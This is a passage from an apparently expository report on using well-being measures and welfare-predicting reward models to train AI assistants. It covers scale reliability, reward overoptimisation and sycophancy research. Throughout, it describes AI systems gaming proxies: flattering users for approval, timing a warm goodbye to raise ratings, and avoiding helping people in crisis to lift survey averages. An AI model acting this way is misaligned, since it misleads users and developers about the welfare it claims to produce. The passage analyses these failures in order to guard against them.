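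Life satisfaction also responds to real events. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, reproduced the results of 73 economics papers on well-being. The findings they collected include drops in satisfaction after physical violence, exposure to the Chernobyl disaster and falling into poverty. But nobody was trying to influence the answers in these cases, so the results do not show that the measure would remain valid if an AI were optimising for it.

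| Instrument | Best-supported property | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | Order, for average mood | Heavy burden on the respondent |
| Day reconstruction | Order, for average mood | Finer changes in mood |
| Life satisfaction | Order, and roughly equal intervals | No natural zero |
| Satisfaction with a job, home or partner | Order, and a roughly linear link to later behaviour | Covers one part of life |
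| PERMA Profiler | Detail about separate parts of life | No agreed weights |
| WELLBYs | Those of life satisfaction | Need a zero when lives get longer or shorter |
| Physiological signs | Continuous recording | Depend on self-reports for their meaning |

No instrument in the table has good evidence that its scores would keep tracking welfare while a capable system was trying to raise them.

### Noise and the size of effects

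People's answers to questions about their well-being vary even when their lives haven't changed. Krueger and Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. Net affect correlated at 0.64 between the two interviews, and life satisfaction at 0.59. Lucas describes a study in which people answered the same life-satisfaction question at the start and end of a one-hour interview, and the two answers correlated at only 0.62. Studies that followed people for years and separated lasting differences from momentary noise estimated the reliability of a single question at about 0.67 to 0.75.

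Suppose life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points in the population and a reliability of 0.6. Noise then accounts for 40 per cent of the variance, so its standard deviation is about 1.3 points. In the opening section's example, welfare was 0.6 points higher after the challenging reply than after the reassuring one, a difference too small to detect in one user's answer.

The differences between groups are often no larger. Kaiser and Lepinteur analysed answers from 1.2 million Americans on the 0–10 ladder, adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. Unemployed people scored 0.66 points lower than others, and people with a partner scored 0.41 points higher than those without. A doubling of income was associated with a score about 0.28 points higher. These are associations, so the causal effects may be smaller or larger.

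An assistant will rarely change a life as much as losing a job does. For a standard trial (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent significance level), a developer would need about 145 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.66 points, and about 6,300 to detect one of 0.1. Krueger and Schkade conclude that such measures, though less reliable than those of income or education, are probably good enough for comparing the averages of groups. They are therefore more suitable for comparing two versions of a system than for scoring a single conversation. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Positive AI* that well-being changes slowly, while developers optimise AI systems in fast cycles. Follow-up surveys can serve as a training signal, but only after a delay.

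### The scale problem

Suppose a survey has three possible answers: not too happy, pretty happy and very happy. In group A, 40 per cent give the lowest answer and 60 per cent the highest. Everyone in group B gives the middle one. If researchers score the answers 1, 2 and 3, A has the higher average, 2.2 to 2.0. But the respondents only chose words, and the step from the lowest answer to the middle one may be three times as large as the step from the middle to the highest. Scores of 0, 3 and 4 would then be accurate, and B would have the higher average, 3.0 to 2.4.

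Writing g₁ for the lower step and g₂ for the upper one, the difference between the groups is

A − B = 0.6 g₂ − 0.4 g₁

because 60 per cent of A and nobody in B is above the upper step, while everyone in B and only 60 per cent of A is above the lower one. B leads whenever the lower step is more than one and a half times as large as the upper one. If a larger share of A than of B were above both steps, no rescoring could put B ahead.

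In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue more generally that people who give the same answer can still differ in how happy they are. Ranking two groups by average happiness without assuming anything about its distribution therefore requires conditions that Bond and Lang think are unlikely ever to hold. A standard alternative is to assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, but rescaling happiness can then reverse the ranking unless both curves have exactly the same spread. Suppose the first group has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The first group is happier on average on this scale. If true happiness is the exponential of these numbers, which keeps every individual in the same order, the averages become about 3.8 and 4.5, and the second group is happier.

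The conditions failed in all nine research areas that Bond and Lang tested, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* concludes that the findings depend heavily on the distribution of happiness one assumes or the social welfare function one adopts. The social welfare function matters because a prioritarian, who gives more weight to gains for the worst-off, could rescore the answers as 0, 3 and 4 even if they thought the steps between answers were equal.

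*A Happy Probability* (2024) replies that we should ask how close ratings come to having equal intervals, because asking whether they have equal intervals or only an order is too narrow. Kaiser and Lepinteur have since tried to measure this with an index, C, which is the standard deviation of the steps between answers divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. In the three-answer example, B overtakes A when C passes 0.2, and scoring the answers 0, 3 and 4 gives a C of 0.5.

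To find out how people use a real scale, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The respondents then placed the eleven possible answers along a line to show how far apart they had meant them to be. The markers started in random positions so the screen wouldn't suggest equal spacing. Among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.174 after corrections. About 36 per cent said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5.

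They also checked this with height, which has a true scale. People rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, which produced a C of about 0.14. Other methods gave values between 0.12 and 0.24. Kaiser and Lepinteur call these departures from linearity mild, but on an 11-point scale a C of 0.174 means that step sizes have a standard deviation of about half a point, so one step could easily be twice as large as another.

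Kaiser and Lepinteur then looked for the smallest distortion of the scale that would change the sign of each of 28,522 published or reproduced estimates. About 60 per cent could change sign if any order-preserving scale is allowed, and about 25 per cent could if C is limited to between 0.15 and 0.20. Within that limit, almost no estimate changed sign if it was significant at the 5 per cent level and a paper's conclusions relied on it. So Bond and Lang are right that the answers alone don't guarantee the ranking, but most well-supported findings about direction seem reliable.

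Findings about relative size are much less secure. In the American data, if the steps are equal, someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year to offset the loss of satisfaction that goes with unemployment. With a C of up to 0.2, the figure could be between $186,000 and $312,000. An optimiser needs these ratios whenever it trades one good against another. A developer can be fairly confident that both employment and income go with higher satisfaction and still train a system to trade them at the wrong rate.

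To guard against the problem in the three-answer example, a developer can check whether a proposed change to a system reduces the share of users at or below every point on the scale. If it does, the average rises however the answers are rescored. Many useful changes would fail this test, so it works better as a warning than as a requirement.

### Crude ratings and later behaviour

Kaiser and Oswald tested whether people's ratings of their home, partner, job or health predicted what they did next. They used about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Germany, Britain and Australia, and checked who had moved house, separated, changed job or gone into hospital by the following year. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single rating predicted the action better than a set of economic and social variables that included income and education. The margins were often small. For moving house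 in Germany, the rating (along with age, year and fixed differences between people) accounted for 9.1 per cent of the variation, and the other variables for 8.9 per cent.

The link was also close to a straight line, except for separations. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had a 10 per cent probability of quitting. If each lower point adds about the same amount to that probability, the simplest explanation is that the points are about equally far apart. People could instead be using the scale unevenly while their willingness to leave rises unevenly in a way that cancels this out, but it would be quite a coincidence for this to happen with homes, jobs and health in three countries.

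The study followed people in their ordinary lives. If an assistant persuaded dissatisfied workers to rate their jobs higher, the workers might feel better and fewer might quit, or only the ratings might change and just as many might quit. To tell the difference, a developer would have to run a trial that recorded both what people said and what they did.

### Whether a 7 means the same thing

Happier Lives Institute's *the comparability of subjective scales* describes a reporting function, which converts the strength of a person's feeling into a number. For numbers to be fully comparable, everyone's function must be linear, and each point on the scale must mean the same thing across people and over time. The sliders test only whether each function is linear, so two people could both use equal steps and still report a 7 for feelings of different strength.

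People use rating scales differently, and the effect on an objective depends on how they differ. If one user always rates the same feeling a point lower than another does, the difference cancels when a developer measures the change in each person's answers. It does not cancel if one user's answers cover the whole scale from 0 to 10 while another's stay between 5 and 8. If both gain a fifth of their usual range, the first user's score rises by 2 points and the second's by 0.6. A system trained on the average would then favour people who use more of the scale. Random assignment balances these people between two versions of a system, but users with wider ranges still count for more within each group.

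Calibration could reduce this problem. Some recent research suggests that each person uses scales in much the same way whatever they are rating. If so, a developer could ask everyone to rate something with a known value, such as their own height, and use the results to adjust their other answers. This would let the developer detect habits such as avoiding extreme numbers, but not whether one person's greatest joy is as intense as another's.

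A person's own scale can also change. Suppose a woman rates her life at 5 before a year of using an AI assistant and at 6 afterwards. Looking back, she says her life a year ago was a 3. Her gain is 1 point if her memory is wrong and 3 points if her scale has shifted. Asking people to rate an earlier period of their lives again can show that something has changed, but not whether it was the scale or the memory.

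A control group removes the effect of changes in how everyone uses the rating scale, such as those that come with age, but not of changes the assistant causes. An assistant that introduces people to better ways of living may raise their standards, so that they give lower scores to lives that have improved. An assistant can also raise scores without improving lives by lowering people's expectations.

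### Lived and remembered experience

In 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman published a study of 154 patients having colonoscopies. The patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every 60 seconds, and afterwards judged the total pain. These judgements correlated closely with their pain at the worst moment and during the last few minutes. The procedures lasted between 4 minutes and more than an hour, but patients did not remember the long ones as especially bad.

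Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. It also fits the cold-water experiment described earlier, in which most people preferred the longer trial with the milder ending.

The same effect could distort the ratings an assistant collects at the end of each conversation. If users remember conversations as these patients remembered their procedures, the assistant could raise its scores with one delightful moment and a warm goodbye, and an hour of frustration in between would hardly lower them. Collecting ratings at random moments would make this harder, because the assistant couldn't predict which moments would be rated.

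Memory seems to distort reports less when they cover an ordinary day. In the study by Schneider and colleagues, people's evening diaries gave almost the same ranking of average mood as prompts throughout the day. Lucas describes research suggesting that people recall recent feelings from the events themselves, but that when they look further back, they rely more on general beliefs about how they usually feel. A question about yesterday may therefore be a reasonable substitute for experience sampling, but a question about the past year may be a poor one. However, an optimiser might learn to arrange people's evenings to improve their answers, which nobody was doing in the diary study.

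### Biased and missing answers

People may give answers they think others want to hear. Someone who likes an assistant may not want to tell it that life has got worse, and someone who suspects that an employer will see the answers has reason to sound content. A bias that affects everyone equally cancels in a comparison between two versions of a system. But if one version is friendlier and its users answer more politely as a result, their politeness looks like a gain in welfare. Having an independent organisation question both groups in the same way would help.

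Earlier survey questions could also influence an answer, but in the one-hour interviews that Lucas describes, the questions asked in between had no major effect on the final life-satisfaction rating.

Surveys miss some people. The phone study by Schneider and colleagues required a suitable smartphone, which ruled out about 30 per cent of those screened. The analysis included only participants who completed at least four reports with each method, and a person in a crisis may well complete none. People who stop using a product because it harmed them are also unlikely to fill in its surveys.

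Missing survey answers can reverse the apparent effect of a system. For example, a system might have 1,000 users, of whom 900 have a life satisfaction of 7 and 100 are in crisis at 2. The true average is 6.5. If 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second answer the survey, the measured average is 6.86. Now the system helps the people in crisis, whose satisfaction rises to 4, and 60 per cent of them feel well enough to respond. The true average rises to 6.7, but the measured average falls to 6.77. A system trained to raise the measured average would learn to avoid giving this help.

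The developer could at least show the uncertainty by reporting the range of possible averages. Before the assistant helped anyone, 260 of the 1,000 users had not answered. If all of them were at 0, the average would be 5.08, and if all were at 10, it would be 7.68. To narrow this range, the developer could pick some of the missing people at random and try much harder to reach them, by telephone or in person. Predicting the missing ratings from what people write or how they look on video would be cheaper, but a model trained only on those who answered could be wrong about those who didn't.

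## Reward models that predict welfare

An AI system in training may need millions of scores, but a survey can measure only the welfare of the people who answer it, often weeks after the events that affected them. Developers produce the scores with a reward model, a learned function that scores outcomes or behaviour. Most reward models predict which answer people will prefer, but the same method can predict how good a situation is for the person in it.

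### Fitting scores to comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a number, so developers usually collect comparisons. They assume that each item has a score r, and that a rater's chance of choosing A over B depends on the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is the choice rule from the opening section with two options and β set to 1. Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If 75 per cent of raters choose A, its score is higher than the other option's by ln 3, or about 1.1.

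The reward model is usually a neural network that reads a description and outputs r. Training reduces the loss, −log P(chosen over rejected). Suppose the network scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.0, and a rater chooses A. The formula gives that choice a probability of 0.38, so the loss is 0.97. The correction to each score is proportional to 1 − 0.38, or 0.62. If the scores are adjusted directly with a step size of 0.5, A rises to 0.81 and B falls to 0.69, which raises the probability of the rater's choice to 0.53. In a real network, the correction changes shared weights, so the scores of similar descriptions change as well.

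The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If 75 per cent choose A over B, and 75 per cent choose B over C, then A's score is 2.2 above C's, and 90 per cent should choose A over C. If only 80 per cent do, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, and training produces scores that fit them approximately.

Adding 10 to every score changes none of these predictions, so comparisons alone don't determine the point at which a life is neither good nor bad. The gap between two scores reflects how far raters agree, not how much welfare is at stake. If 99 per cent of raters would rather find £11 than £10, the gap is 4.6. If 75 per cent think curing someone's back pain is better for them than doubling their income, the gap is 1.1. A system that treated these gaps as amounts of welfare would value the extra pound about four times as highly as the advantage of the cure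 over the doubled income.

### Asking which situation is better for the person

Developers can use the same formula to predict welfare if they change what raters compare. Raters read two descriptions of a person's situation, instead of two answers, and say which is better for that person. In the opening section's example, the user preferred the reassuring reply about leaving a job to the challenging one. Raters who read how the user was doing four weeks after each reply might well prefer the situation that followed the challenging one.

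The developer then has to score each reply by predicting the situations it leads to. Suppose the reward model gives 2 to "has found a better job" and −1 to "still in the old job and resentful". If the challenging reply leads to the better job half the time, its expected score is 0.5. If the reassuring reply does so 30 per cent of the time, its score is −0.1. An error in either the probabilities or the scores can reverse the ranking. A reward model that is given only the reply has to predict both at once, so it is hard to tell which prediction was wrong.

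Raters who compare outcomes have less reason to reward flattery. But they judge a stranger's life from a few lines, so their labels reflect the mistakes people make when they imagine paraplegia or sudden wealth.

### Written scenarios and silent videos

An early attempt at this kind of label is the utilitarianism task in ETHICS, a collection of over 130,000 examples. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used the collection in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* to test what language models had learned about morality. Paid workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in the scenario, from the perspective of a typical American. The researchers chose pleasantness because pleasure and pain strongly influence well-being. In one pair, someone's mother either insists on getting texts during a first date or insists on coming along. Other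 workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded those with substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly. The researchers filtered the examples in the hard test to remove superficial cues.

| Model | Normal test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-base | 73.4 | 44.9 |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 73.7 | 64.8 |
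| RoBERTa-large | 79.5 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9 | 67.4 |

Far more capable models have since replaced these, but their errors still show what a ranking test can miss. RoBERTa-large scored a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty one at −1.7. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,101 at 11.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that 98 per cent of people would prefer to win the smaller sum. The model also scored the death of everyone on Earth higher than a severe car accident, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to insensitivity to scale. The labels probably contributed, since they concerned one person's experience and did not train the model to add up welfare across people.

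*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to video with two datasets of silent clips lasting about 14 seconds. For one of them, Video Cognitive Empathy, about 13 people per clip chose from 27 emotions and rated their strength. The dataset has 61,046 clips. The best model's top prediction was among viewers' three strongest emotions for 68.9 per cent of clips, compared with 35.7 per cent for always answering "amusement".

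The other dataset, Video to Valence, ranks 26,670 of these clips by pleasantness. It includes only pairs on which at least eight of nine people agreed. The best model ranked 86.7 per cent of pairs correctly but put only 44.6 per cent of lists of three or four clips in the right order. Predicting the rankings from viewers' reported joy alone was 51 per cent accurate, barely better than chance, while using all 27 reported emotions was 89.6 per cent accurate. A developer who scored clips by how much joy they produced would therefore miss most of what makes one clip more pleasant than another.

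Mazeika and colleagues wanted an alternative to the clicks and watch time that recommender systems maximise, because content that provokes envy or anger can hold people's attention and still be bad for them. They call pleasure the least contentious intrinsic good. But raters had to choose the clip that other raters would find more pleasant, so the labels record beliefs about what a mostly American group of paid workers enjoys. The researchers advise against using the data in deployed products, partly because a model that predicts emotions could also help make content more persuasive or addictive.

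### Estimating life satisfaction across countries

General-purpose language models can estimate welfare without special training. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four models on data from 64,000 World Values Survey participants in 64 countries. In each prompt, they described one person's age, income, health, sense of freedom and other characteristics, and asked the model to estimate that person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

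An ordinary linear regression missed people's actual answers by 1.37 points on average. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 missed by 1.57, and Gemma 3, the least accurate, by 1.80. The comparison favours the regression because it was trained on four-fifths of the survey, while the language models had no training on the task, and stronger models have appeared since. But even the regression's error is about twice the gap in life satisfaction between unemployed Americans and others. Random errors of this size mostly cancel when a developer compares large groups, but the study also found several systematic errors, which do not cancel.

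All four models gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom, and too much to unemployment and poor health. All except Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave too much weight to education. The models understated the differences between countries. After adjustment for personal characteristics, satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, yet the models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere. If the survey pattern is causal, an aid programme that used these models to choose between cash and another benefit would undervalue cash where it does the most good.

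In a further experiment, the researchers gave the models fabricated papers claiming, for instance, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then asked about cases in between, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted according to how closely the wording resembled each extreme, while Claude's moved only slightly. Guessing by resemblance is reasonable without other evidence, but a reward model that did this would give confident scores to situations nobody has studied.

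### Rewards from simulated users

Developers can also simulate the person instead of predicting a rating from a description. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to support people in distress, who were simulated by another model, DeepSeek-V3. Each simulated user had a personality, background, goal and hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasoned about how the user would feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

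The best version's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent, and performance in mathematics hardly changed. During training, the model praised users more and expressed deep empathy about eight times as often, but still rarely gave advice.

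Wang and colleagues call the rewards verifiable because each change in the score follows from explicit reasoning steps, but nobody verified that a person felt better. DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing by default, so a habit that pleased this simulator but irritated real people would have raised both the training reward and the test score. Some evidence weighs against this concern. The trained model scored 59.6 with a stricter version of the simulator that it had not encountered in training, and scores from this kind of simulator correlate with established psychological questionnaires. But the target is still mood at the end of a conversation of at most ten turns. The training prompt also gave the model the goal of improving a friend's mood or becoming closer to them, so a user's attachment to the assistant counts as success.

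Training with the stricter simulator worked less well, even when the researchers tested the model on that same simulator (44.7 instead of 59.6). They suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. If so, the simulated users that are easiest to learn from may not be the most realistic.

### What accuracy does not test

Ranking accuracy checks only the order of scores. If a developer multiplied every score by ten, accuracy would stay the same but the implied probabilities would move towards 0 and 1. A calibrated model's 80 per cent predictions come true 80 per cent of the time. A system needs calibration when it weighs an unlikely large benefit against a likely small one. Discarding contested pairs, as both ETHICS and Video to Valence did, makes calibration harder because the model gets no near-ties to train on. Developers can rescale the scores after training,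 using labels that keep the disagreement.

Keeping the disagreement raises another problem, since raters split for different reasons. An even split between city life and country life may mean that the two are about equally good for everyone, or that each suits some people very well and others badly. A single score can't distinguish these cases. The model also needs information about the person whose life it is scoring, and training data from similar people. Correcting the model for one group can shift its estimates for another. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa tends to be lower than elsewhere, its errors for that region shrank, but its predictions for Latin America also changed.

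A reward model also has to score situations outside its training data, because the system trained with it will be pushed toward high scores in those situations too. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data gives little evidence of how well the model does this. Developers could leave whole types of situation, such as bereavement or emigration, out of the training data and test how well the model predicts people's reports about them. This would still not cover situations that only a new system could create.

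### Rewarding holidays because happy people take them

A model can predict welfare accurately and still be wrong about what improves it. Suppose half of a population has secure, well-paid work and an average life satisfaction of 7.5, while the other half averages 5.5. Each year, 80 per cent of the secure group and 20 per cent of the other group take a holiday abroad. Even if a holiday has no lasting effect on anyone, those who travelled will average 7.1 and those who stayed at home 5.9.

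A reward model whose only input is whether a person took a holiday will credit each trip with 1.2 points. Its predictions will be correct on average for new people from the same population, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the problem. But an assistant trained on its scores will learn to persuade workers in insecure jobs to borrow for a trip. As more of these workers take holidays, the correlation will break down and the predicted gains will not occur.

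In this example, adding job security to the model's inputs solves the problem, because travellers are no happier than other people with the same job security. In real data, some common causes go unrecorded, such as good health or an outgoing temperament. Adding more inputs can also hide real effects. Once Pataranutaporn and colleagues held income, marriage and occupation constant, education had little association with life satisfaction. If schooling raises people's incomes, that comparison leaves out any satisfaction they gain from the extra income. A reward model could therefore undervalue a training course even if it matched the survey perfectly.

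The most direct remedy is to pay for holidays for randomly chosen applicants and compare their later satisfaction with that of the applicants who weren't chosen. A developer can't run a trial for every kind of advice, but a few dozen trials would show whether the reward model's predicted gains resemble real ones.

### The overoptimisation curve

Overoptimisation means raising a proxy past the point where the true quantity begins to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised against the smaller models and recorded how the larger model's score changed.

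They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a model's outputs have moved from those it produced originally. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the true score followed

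R = d(α − βd)

where α measures how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly optimisation later works against it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
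| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The reward model's own score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, R = d(α − β log d).

The policy's true score peaked higher when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at about the same distance.

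Ordinary noise would slow the rise in the true score but could not make it fall. If half the variation in a proxy is noise, under simple assumptions half of any gain in the proxy is real. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data, where features that used to indicate quality no longer do. They note the resemblance to the theorem on omitted goods. They also describe a counterpart of the holiday problem. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation then makes answers longer without making them more informative.

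Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), performance then follows the same curve as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the true score a developer can reach depends on the amount of data. A model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score that the researchers could reach grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since √log M rises by only 40 per cent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The pattern held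 when random noise reversed a third of the labels, though it fitted less closely.

Their theory bounds the gain at

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the bound and risks exploiting errors, so the safe distance grows only with the logarithm of the data. Doubling it takes roughly the square of the number of comparisons, such as a million in place of a thousand.

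Both experiments used a model as the ground truth, so the curves leave out any difference between what raters say and what they intend, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model that predicts welfare adds a second possible difference, between what raters think of a situation and how the person in it fares, so welfare could start to fall while the raters' approval was still rising.

### Ensembles, penalties and stopping early

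An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, for instance on different samples of the data. Suppose three of them score a familiar reply at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a strange one at 0.5, 0.8 and 3.5. The strange reply has the higher average, 1.6 to 1.0, but the familiar one has the higher minimum, 0.9 to 0.5. Choosing by the minimum protects against errors that only some of the models make, but not against errors they share, as when all three learned from the same survey that holidays make people happy. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

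Caution also disadvantages people who are rare in the data. The models' scores will differ most for these people, so a system that uses only the lowest score will be slowest to try anything new for them. The better response is to collect more labels from them.

Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. Ideally, the trained policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the true score at any given KL divergence, so it acted like early stopping. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

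The penalty measures how unusual an answer is for the original model, but for welfare it should measure how unusual a life the answer leads to. Suppose the original assistant suggested a risky loan in one conversation in a hundred. Suggesting it every time would add log 100, or about 4.6, to the divergence, which is well within the range of these experiments. A complete change of tone could add more without affecting anyone's welfare. Penalizing predicted situations that differ from those the raters judged would be closer to what is needed, though it relies on the same uncertain predictions about consequences.

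Collecting new labels addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers divide the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each round, the final true score rises by βd log k, assuming α and β stay constant from round to round. New labels train the reward model on situations that the system has begun to produce, but they don't correct errors that the raters keep making.

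Early stopping is the simplest remedy and depends least on the reward model, but it requires knowing when the true score has peaked. In the experiments, the researchers could measure that score at every stage. Developers who train for welfare would have to release intermediate versions to randomly chosen groups of users and survey them weeks later. Because detecting small changes takes thousands of users, developers could run only a few such checks and would have to rely on the reward model between them.

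## Training on later outcomes instead of immediate approval

Developers have trained assistants mostly on immediate ratings, because a user can rate a reply in a second, while a survey weeks after the conversation is slow and expensive. People often like being agreed with, so this training tends to make agreeable replies more common, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy.

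### How approval rewards agreement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

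A modest change in the weights given to the primary signal and user feedback can change which reply scores higher overall. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user feedback scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the candid reply scores 0.66 and the flattering one 0.58. If it has 60 per cent, the candid reply scores 0.62 and the flattering one 0.66.

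OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. Because the update combined several changes, it's impossible to tell from OpenAI's account how much of the shift came from the clicks.

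*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) measured how common such agreement is and how it affects people. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 48 per cent more often than human advisers did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all from cases where the community had said they were. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable, according to The Decoder.

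Three experiments then compared a sycophantic AI with one that disapproved of the user's behaviour. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version relative to the disapproving one.

| | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
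|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human changed these effects. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to the AI. Training on those ratings would therefore reward sycophancy.

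The experiments had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the imagined dilemmas, the forum had already judged the user to be wrong, so less certainty was an improvement by that standard. No community had judged the conflicts in the live chats, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The study recorded participants' intentions but did not check later whether they made peace or were better off.

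### A trial that measured well-being weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that followed up 2,302 people who were broadly representative of UK adults. The team was mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being, and talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

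The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight, the model discussed a problem from the participant's chosen area. Its instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for concrete steps, and included personal information about the participant. In the ninth, the control group, participants talked to the model about their hobbies or interests. Participants answered the questionnaires again straight after the conversation, and about 95 per cent returned to answer them two to three weeks later.

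At the follow-up, 75.6 per cent of people in the advice groups said they had followed the model's advice. They were hardly more cautious when more was at stake. Of those with the most serious problems, 62 per cent followed the advice, and the share was also above 60 per cent for advice with large or lasting consequences.

The researchers combined the questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the change in this score was 0.09 less favourable in the advice groups than in the hobby group. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02 (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.04), so the advice had no detectable lasting effect compared with a chat about hobbies. Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. It also raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 compared with impersonal advice, but only to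 the level of the hobby group. Symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened noticeably in about 6 to 8 per cent of people, at similar rates in every group.

### What the hobby group reveals

Without a control group, the trial would have looked like a success. Three-quarters of people followed the advice. When asked whether it had made them feel better, they gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who ignored it, and their well-being also improved more. The hobby group showed the same pattern, since the model also gave many suggestions about hobbies.

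| | Personal advice | Hobby chat |
|---|---|---|
| Said they followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Difference in "felt better" rating between followers and others | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Difference in well-being change between followers and others | 0.11 | 0.17 |

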